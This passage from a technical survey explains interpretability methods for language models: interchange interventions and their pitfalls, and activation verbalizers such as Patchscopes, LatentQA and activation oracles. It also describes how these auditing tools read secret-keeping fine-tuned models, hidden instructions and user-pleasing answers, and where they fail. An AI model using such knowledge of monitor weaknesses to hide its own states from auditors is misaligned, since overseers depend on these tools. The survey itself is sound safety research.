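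Ordinary descriptions did better on the input test, while output-based ones did better on the output test. For neurons in a Llama model, ordinary descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For features of the main activations in Google's Gemma 2, ordinary descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Combining the two kinds of description generally gave the best results on both tests, with gains of 6 to 10 points for Gemma 2.

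One feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. A reader needs both descriptions to see that it helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features where both had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar, in 23% they described parts of a larger whole, in 23% the output description was more general, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Two translators can therefore disagree about a feature without either being wrong, if one describes what triggers it and the other describes what it promotes.

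A feature's effect on the output can also help researchers find inputs that make it fire. Some features look dead because they never fire on the texts researchers search. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for such features from the tokens they promote or suppress, and got 62% of those from the main activations to fire, along with 9% of those from one type of layer. The features that fired had looked dead only because the searched texts didn't activate them. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, so the result doesn't show that the features matter in ordinary text.

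Both of their tests are lenient. "The word 'stop'" could pass the input test if one of the five sentences said "don't stop", and a vague description could pass the output test if the two random features produced text about something else. Paulo and colleagues had earlier scored output descriptions with a more graded measure, based on how much easier the description is to guess after reading the altered text. Features with high fuzzing scores tended to do slightly worse on this measure. One feature made Gemma 2 write words about reputation but had no simple description of what triggered it, so a feature can have a low prediction score even when its effect is easy to state.

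Amplifying a feature also shows only what it can do at values the researchers chose. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a feature that predicts sentiment. Amplifying it may make the model's text more cheerful even if the model does not use it to judge whether a review is positive. Testing whether it does requires changing the feature to values it takes in normal use while the model is judging a review.

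## A network matched to an algorithm by swapping internal states

Researchers can test whether a network uses a value it encodes by replacing it with the value from another run, so the test uses numbers the network really produces. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) used such swaps in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test whether a small network solves a puzzle by the steps a person might write down.

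The puzzle, called *hierarchical equality*, takes four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The answer is True if "a equals b" has the same truth value as "c equals d", so it is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but False for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm compares *a* with *b*, compares *c* with *d*, and then compares the two results. Here, a translation is a claim such as "this part of the first layer holds the truth value of 'a equals b'".

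The network had three layers and received each object as a list of random numbers. It answered perfectly, even on objects it had never seen. But this doesn't show that it follows the obvious algorithm, because other algorithms give the same answers. For example, the network might carry object *a* forward unchanged and do all the comparing at the end.

Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change inside the network.

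### One swap by hand

An *interchange intervention* needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the chosen part of the activation from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. She then makes the same swap in the algorithm, where she can work out the result herself:

| Run | Does a equal b? | Does c equal d? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
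| Base: (A, B, C, C) | no | yes | False |
| Source: (D, D, E, F) | yes | no | False |
| Base, with "a equals b" copied from the source | yes | yes | True |

If the translation is right, the network should now answer True. Neither original run gave that answer, so a part that held only the final answer would fail the test. A part that held object *a* would also fail, because copying D over A gives (D, B, C, C), for which the answer is still False.

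The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (pairs with the same output after the swap) / (pairs tested)

With only two possible answers, a useless translation scores about 50%.

The test requires an algorithm to compare the network with. An auditor testing the claim "this part holds the model's suspicion that it is being tested" would have to say in advance how the model should respond when she copies in that part's state from another conversation.

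### Finding where the value is stored

One could try groups of neurons one after another, but the value may be spread over many neurons that also hold other things. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden numbers are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first input's value should turn the answer to True. But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays False.

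The hidden numbers are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so no single neuron holds the first input. If we rotate the hidden numbers back, copy the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is True.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation. Let *R* be a rotation matrix, and let *P* keep the first *k* coordinates and set the rest to zero. The swapped activation is

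h_new = R⁻¹ [ (I − P) R h_base + P R h_source ]

DAS makes many such swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts *R* by gradient descent to reduce the mismatches. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses *k*, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns *k*.

In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that computes both equalities. The best match using whole neurons reached 73%. For the algorithm that carries object *a* forward, DAS got no higher than 52% in that layer. (These are the best of three attempts, scored on the pairs that DAS learned from.)

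Geiger and colleagues then searched for object *a* inside the part that held "a equals b" and scored 51%, so the part seems to hold the relation itself. They ran the same check on BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". One part matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with 100% accuracy, but they could split it into two pieces that each held one of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The translation "this part holds whether one word implies the other" had therefore passed the swap test, although the part held the two words and BERT worked out the relation later.

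Finding a location also doesn't reveal which values mean "equal" and which mean "different". *PLOT* (2026) points out that the result of such a search specifies an intervention but doesn't map neural values to the algorithm's values. Swaps alone can't distinguish "a equals b" from "a differs from b", because copying one also copies the other. In this puzzle, we can tell which value is which by looking at the inputs.

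### A map flexible enough to match anything

DAS describes an activation in new coordinates before swapping. The function that does this is the *alignment map*. DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task perfectly. They make five assumptions:

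- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers, the usual design for language models, when the weights are random and the arithmetic has unlimited precision.

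The proof works because each activation identifies its input, so the map can act like a lookup table. One coordinate holds the algorithm's variable, and the others keep everything else about the input. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which the inverse map must turn back into an activation. Nothing restricts which activation that is, so one can define the map so that its inverse returns an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce the resulting output.

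A map might exist without anyone being able to learn it from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps and scored them on swaps that were not in the training data. In the hierarchical equality puzzle, linear maps no longer captured "a equals b" by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. The neural network maps had nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, and over 80% IIA on networks with random weights that had never learned the puzzle.

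They also tried language models from the Pythia family on texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger of the four models learned this task. But with a flexible map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialized versions of all four sizes, none of which could do the task. Anyone relying on that score alone would conclude that an untrained network tracks which person is the giver.

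The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names absent from training, it failed on the random version of the largest model. It still matched perfectly on the trained version, where a linear map also did reasonably well. A high IIA is therefore much better evidence when the test inputs differ from the training inputs in content as well as wording.

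Learned maps also sometimes fall short of what the theorem shows is possible. For the algorithm that carries object *a* forward, even the flexible maps stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect a larger map would have succeeded.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

Rotations can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how with a network that has one input *x*, three hidden units and one output *y*:

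h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals *x*, and h₃ carries it there. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ could change the output, but it is always zero. Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with *x* = 1 in the base and *x* = 5 in the source:

1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
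2. Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the base has the value 1/√2 and the source has 5/√2.
3. Adding the difference of 4/√2 in that direction changes the base to (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This is exactly what copying h₃ would have produced, but the direction only appears to carry *x* to the output. The information comes from h₁ and the effect comes from h₂, and the two are unconnected in a normal run.

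Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should fill in "Mary", which requires tracking which name came first. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributed little to this, but DAS still found a direction there. Swapping along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. This large effect is suspicious because swapping the block's whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference.

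They then removed the portion of the direction that can't affect the block's output, and the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the same removal only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.) This kind of mistake can easily happen in feed-forward blocks. This one compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on its output.

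Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, including ones that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected portion too. They calculate that even h₃ fails the removal check in the three-unit network, since it keeps only 20% of its effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

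That figure depends on how the remaining direction is scaled. Stretching it back to length 1, as the usual formula for such swaps requires, gives an output of 5, and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also passes, so this example can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the roles in their example depend partly on how the network is described, because rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction the one that carries *x*. They point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

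The objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. Swapping along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. They got about the same figure when they repeated the search, and 70% when they searched the residual stream instead. They also criticize the measure of preference, because it would count a fall in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

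In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to match the algorithm "give the source's answer", so the match doesn't show how the model recalls facts.

Both groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. By the standards of DAS, nobody should have accepted the feed-forward direction. But the reply doesn't rule out that a direction with a high IIA could be misleading in the same way.

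### Swapped states that no input produces

The swapped state (3, 2, 1) can't occur in a normal run of the three-unit network, where h₁ always equals h₃ and h₂ is always zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swaps produce unnatural states quite generally.

Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with the source at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the disc, even though each coordinate has a natural value on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that repeated swaps of this kind will eventually produce points outside almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on real networks,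 including a version of DAS, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It does harm when the unnatural state activates a pathway that normal runs don't use, since that pathway may happen to produce the predicted output. The swap may also change behavior in ways the test doesn't measure. Which pathway produced the output is crucial if the claim is that the network normally uses this part, but irrelevant if the claim is only that changing this part can control the answer.

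Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search that keeps swapped states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The penalty should make misleading pathways less common, but it can't rule them out in a particular result.

### What a restricted map assumes

A match is stronger evidence when the map has less freedom, because it is less likely to arise by luck. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on networks with random weights. No rotation raised IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but some did when it was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. So even a map limited to rotations can produce a match by luck if the hidden layer has enough neurons.

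Restricting the map to rotations also assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions, an idea known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Requiring each variable to match whole neurons assumes even more. If the network stores something in a nonlinear form, a rotation will miss it, and the low score will look like evidence that it isn't there. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed in a similar way.

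In the third layer of the hierarchical equality network, linear maps fail and flexible maps succeed. Either the layer still encodes "a equals b" in a nonlinear form or the flexible map computes it, and we can't tell which from IIA. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps because the IIA of these maps rose with the largest Pythia model's task performance during training, while a flexible enough map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

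*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, shows that linear maps can mislead too. Its example is a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The model's activations also record whether the subject is male or female. Suppose one coordinate is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and another is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A swap along the diagonal between them, from "the woman" into "the man", adds 3 to both coordinates. The singular/plural coordinate goes from −1 to +2, so the model writes "the man next to the counter are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

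Makelov and colleagues' example relied on a unit that is always zero in normal runs. Here, the model uses the singular/plural direction all the time, so a search for inactive pathways would miss the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in practice, in a grammar task and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary for a faithful translation but not sufficient. A false account of why a model refused a request would be much harder to spot than the error here, since English speakers know that gender doesn't decide between "is" and "are".

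Other recent work adds partial safeguards. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) keeps the map linear, partly because this lets researchers compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable a separate part of the network, penalizing maps that hide a real influence, and swapping several variables at once, though it acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs on which every swap matches, because a single IIA score doesn't show where the failures are. A score of 90% could mean occasional errors everywhere or complete failure on one kind of input.

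Swaps are more reliable when they only have to choose between explanations that someone has already written down. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies image networks with a built-in layer of yes-or-no values, so nobody has to learn a map. All the networks scored at least 97.6% on new images of the usual kind. Those that relied on ink color scored 100%, but the algorithm they were meant to follow mispredicted 52% of the swaps considered, which accuracy alone could not have revealed. The paper proves that if the network's real algorithm is one of the 64 candidates, any candidate that passes the swap tests will also predict the remaining swaps correctly.

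## Language models that answer questions about another model's activations

An auditor often has no explanation to test by swapping, only a question such as "What is the model unsure about?" She can ask a *verbalizer*, a language model that receives activations and writes text about them. But a verbalizer can also draw on general knowledge or guess well, so a correct answer may depend little on the activations.

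### How an activation gets into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a method that needs no training. Suppose we want to know whether a model's activation for "United States" encodes the country's largest city:

1. Run the model on a text that mentions the United States, and save the activation at the token "States".
2. Run the model again on the prompt "The largest city in x".
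3. At some layer, replace the activation of "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing, and check whether "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every pairing of a layer to copy from with a layer to copy into. For each layer they copied from, they counted an answer as correct if it appeared with *any* of the layers they copied into. On this measure, the method clearly beat a linear probe on six of twelve kinds of question. For example, it named a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. (The probe could only give answers from its training examples, which is a severe handicap when most companies have different chief executives.)

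These scores don't show that the activation encodes the answer. It may encode only "United States", and the layers after the replacement may then supply "New York". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later computation can add information. They also kept only facts that the model, GPT-J, had already completed correctly from an ordinary text prompt, so GPT-J would have scored 100% from the text alone.

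### Training a verbalizer

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model, the verbalizer, on activations paired with questions and answers. The activations come from synthetic conversations in which the assistant has a hidden instruction about how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from part of a conversation and learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples that part leaves out the instruction, so the verbalizer has to detect the instruction's influence on later activations.

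Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA conversations, seven sets of yes-or-no questions (such as whether a review is positive), and a task called *context prediction*. In context prediction, the verbalizer receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them.

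An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. Scaling *v* to the length of *h* lets the oracle accept activations from any layer, whatever their length.

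Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some of these models had learned a secret word in fine-tuning and gave hints about it, but the word never appeared in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states, so it must have recovered something that wasn't in the input text. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they rarely express doubt because they weren't trained to.

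### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined whether we can learn anything from verbalizers that we couldn't learn without them. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes and a LatentQA verbalizer on six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, using two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. In the main experiments, the target and the verbalizer started as the same model.

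The baseline was the same language model, given no activations and no special training. It read the original input text followed by the question. As in earlier work, a response counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

They also tested whether text inversion could explain the verbalizers' scores. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset to rebuild the input text from the layer 15 activations of all its tokens. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama.

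| Question | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A country's food | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's maker | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
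| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

LatentQA and the text-only baseline have the same average score. With Ministral, the baseline scored higher (0.68 against 0.61). LatentQA did significantly better on the two questions about athletes, but this may be because it gives short answers. The baseline's answers are longer, and it sometimes runs out of tokens before it reaches the answer.

Despite the tie, the LatentQA verbalizer must have got the country's name from the activations, because it never saw the input text. But its answers don't show whether it read "dollar" in the activation or read "United States" and supplied "dollar" itself. Li and colleagues think such a benchmark can show whether the target model has lost information about its input, but not whether the target model has added knowledge of its own.

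Reconstructing the text from the activations worked almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 95, so the activations contain everything a verbalizer would need to answer by text inversion. The LatentQA verbalizer's scores are therefore no evidence that it does anything more, though this result doesn't prove that it works by inversion.

A single activation preserves much less, and the best BLEU score for text rebuilt from one was 13. One inverter turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The year and the sentence structure survived, but the stadium is a confabulation. Answers based on such text still did about as well as Patchscopes on half the questions, even though Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each. When Li and colleagues allowed Patchscopes only one attempt, it scored at most 0.16, while answers based on the rebuilt text scored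 between 0.21 and 0.49 on every question except the one about stars.

(The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. Running the same code in a different order raised the average from 0.38 to 0.49.)

### Facts that only one model knows

The text-only baseline can show only a limited amount when the target and the verbalizer are copies of the same model. When the baseline reads the input text, it computes much the same activations as the target did, so it has access to the same knowledge. Determining whether an answer came from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge requires models that know different things.

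Li and colleagues created a dataset called PersonaQA, which describes fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then ran it on prompts about the people and asked the verbalizer for the details.

PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the details fit the names, so someone with a Brazilian-sounding name is likely to come from Brazil. The shuffled version reassigns the same details, and in the "fantasy" version the details are invented too. Li and colleagues also made a larger fantasy set to teach the facts to both the model being read and the verbalizer, or to the verbalizer alone. The table shows accuracy with Llama, averaged over the six details.

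| Version | Who learned the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the names | target only | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled details | target only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented details | target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented details, larger set | both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Invented details, larger set | verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

LatentQA got the country right 72% of the time on the original version, but 3% of the time when the details were shuffled. When the verbalizer received activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the unshuffled details better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names. Patchscopes kept some of its score on sports and games, which Li and colleagues attribute to luck, since there are few possible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

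The last row is the most damaging because the target had no information about these people, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Both methods scored slightly higher than when the target did have the information. Some of these answers may be guesses, since each detail in the larger set had at most ten possible values and the verbalizer had learned them in training. Whether the answers were recalled or guessed, the verbalizer attributed information to the target that the target did not have.

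The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret. To answer correctly, the verbalizer would have to write made-up words it had never seen, and it might fail at that even if the activations encoded them. The activations may also have lacked the information. On the larger set, a linear probe got between 18% and 38% right, so it recovered some of the details but not many.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own test with shuffled but real details, giving the target only a sentence with the person's name. Their oracles for three open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. So a verbalizer with broader training can recover some facts that only the target has learned. The target models had learned these facts unevenly, answering over 80% of open questions correctly but scoring close to chance when the same facts came up as yes-or-no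 questions.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest three controls for any verbalizer. The first is to give the same questions to a model that sees only the input text. If that model does as well, the verbalizer's score isn't evidence that it adds anything. The second is to ask about facts that only the target knows, where a verbalizer that relies on its own knowledge will do no better than guessing. A low score could also mean that the activation lacks the fact, so it helps to check by training a probe on the same activations. The third is to ask about facts that only the verbalizer knows, and to count correct-looking answers against it, since it should say that it can't tell.

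Li and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter models, and larger verbalizers might behave differently. They mostly used questions with short factual answers, though they report the same pattern on some other tasks. They did not test activation oracles.

### The same words in different situations

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the published oracles on questions closer to what an auditor would ask. More than half of an oracle's training data is context prediction, which explicitly teaches the oracle to recover nearby text.

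To rule out text inversion, they had Qwen3 32B work on complete problems and on versions with missing information. One incomplete problem gave a swimming pool's floor area but not its length or width. They inserted identical neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning on both versions. The oracle received only the activations for these phrases, which differed because the earlier text did.

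The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete, and it never correctly identified what was missing. In a similar test, the researchers edited the reason the model was about to reconsider an answer but kept the same words at the tested position. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it only restated a keyword from just before those words.

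Many of the oracle's other answers were hard to check or false. A language model judge rated 49.4% of them as vague or generic. When Qwen was calculating how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that Qwen was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens."

In one experiment, Jakkli and colleagues added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations. The oracle detected the change before it was visible in Qwen's output, while a language model reading the same output detected nothing. So oracles do respond to activations, at least when someone has added a foreign direction to them. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may also add a strong, constant direction, which could be why oracles do well on such models.

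Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle about subjects on which Qwen gives censored answers, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and already contains these facts. Its answers sometimes revealed more when it was given no activations than when it was given the real ones. An auditor who saw only the answers given with real activations would have thought the oracle had uncovered hidden knowledge in the target.

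An oracle can also miss a trait that it shares with the target model. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…*, trained oracles on top of models that already had an odd habit, such as steering conversations toward Italian food. These oracles rarely detected that habit in other models, though they could still detect a fixation on submarines. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the oracle learns to ignore anything that is present in all its training activations but never mentioned in the answers. In most published tests, researchers train the oracle on a normal model and add the habit to a separate copy, but an auditor may not have a version of the model from before it acquired the habit.

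### Training oracles on questions the text can't answer

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix vagueness, hallucination and text inversion by changing how the oracles are trained. Their most effective change was a new set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from the target model's activations on that text. For example, the question might be about a change of approach that the model hasn't yet made.

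They also replaced web text in the context-prediction task with text written by the target model, supplied activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the oracle receives them. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a suite of eleven tests that include naming secret words, predicting whether the model is about to change its mind, and giving specific descriptions without inventing details.

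On AObench, where guessing scores 0, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucination got worse at first, since more specific answers contain more details that can be wrong. As Bauer and colleagues added the other changes, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, but found the new oracle much easier to use.

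One AObench test, adapted from the idea of presenting the same words in different contexts, checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report that the new oracle does considerably better on this test, which is good evidence that it doesn't rely only on the words at the tested position. But an activation also encodes some of the earlier text, so the oracle could pass by recovering that text. Its answers could also differ without being correct.

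A better check would be to train a second model on the same questions but give it all the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues did this once, early in the project, and the second model performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If further tests confirmed it, an oracle could still help find out what a particular activation contains, but it would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose transcript is available.

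They also found that unreliable answers can be filtered out by asking the oracle the same question ten times. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Accepting an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases with an answer. This method catches errors that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't catch the pattern Jakkli and colleagues found, where an oracle asked to predict the result of a calculation kept answering "10" and "12" whatever the problem was.

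Bauer and colleagues dispute an earlier finding by Jakkli and colleagues that oracles could barely detect when a model was adapting its answer to please the user. Bauer and colleagues argue that the oracle answers "No" too readily, and that one should instead compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". On their version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs, which were at most 0.60, so a bias toward "No" can't fully explain their negative result.

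### Recovering the text first

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make text inversion an explicit step. In their system, AVPO, an inverter is given one activation, from the last token of a text, and tries to reconstruct the text without access to any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the inverter's output. If an answer is wrong, a person can read that output to see whether the detail was missing or the second model made the mistake.

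Zhao and colleagues first trained the inverter to copy the source text word for word. This treats every word as equally important, so they then had it write eight versions of each text and scored them:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

*G* measures whether the second model could answer a question about the general meaning from that version, and *D* does the same for a question about a detail. *A* measures how well the version's names and numbers match those in the source, and falls if the inverter adds any that the source lacks. Training on pairs of versions then made the inverter more likely to produce the better one and less likely to produce the worse one.

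The tests used texts of up to 64 tokens and activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The overall score for answering the two kinds of question was 0.423 for activation oracles, 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.492 for the best earlier verbalizer. AVPO scored 0.458 after the first stage of training and 0.608 after four rounds of learning from pairs. An inverter built on a smaller, unrelated model, Qwen3 4B, scored 0.624. The same language model provided the *G* and *D* scores in training and marked the final test, so AVPO may have partly learned to produce answers that this model rates highly.

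The clearest difference was in how often the systems made up names. Zhao and colleagues tested the systems on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text new to all of them. The earlier verbalizers gave a false name for 87% to 99% of the patients and the right one for at most 9%. AVPO usually left the name out, giving a false name for 10% and the right one for 3%.

This improvement probably comes from writing the text before any question is asked. A verbalizer that has to answer "What is the patient's name?" will produce a name, while an inverter can write "a patient". AVPO's inverter gave false names in only 6% of cases before it was trained on pairs, so the reduction didn't come from that training. The training also made other results worse. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, which is what the second model scored with no text at all, and more than a quarter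 of the outputs on the main test became highly repetitive.

AVPO makes text inversion visible but is still limited to it, because the training and the tests both reward agreement with the source text. On PersonaQA, a perfect inverter would write the sentence containing the person's name and nothing about their favorite food. The second model would then have no basis for answering a question about that food, even if the activation encoded the answer.

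## Natural language autoencoders and the tests their makers ran

The verbalizers described so far learned from questions with known answers or from the text that produced an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbalizer without either. In their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the verbalizer writes an explanation of one activation, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the original numbers from the explanation alone. The verbalizer learns to write explanations that let the reconstructor do this well.

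This tests predictive sufficiency, and a false explanation can pass, as happened with the swapped translator and its trained partner. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran many other tests, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, to find out how much to trust the English.

### Training the pair

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer is given a fixed prompt to write four or five short passages about an activation, which replaces one token's input vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. It receives the verbalizer's explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and offset convert its last activation into the reconstruction.

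Using plain copies of the language model as the verbalizer and reconstructor didn't work. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the pair a *warm start*. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

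Claude never saw the activations, so these summaries are guesses based on the text. The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, lasts through the rest of training. (*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the guesses matter by starting from implausible ones.)

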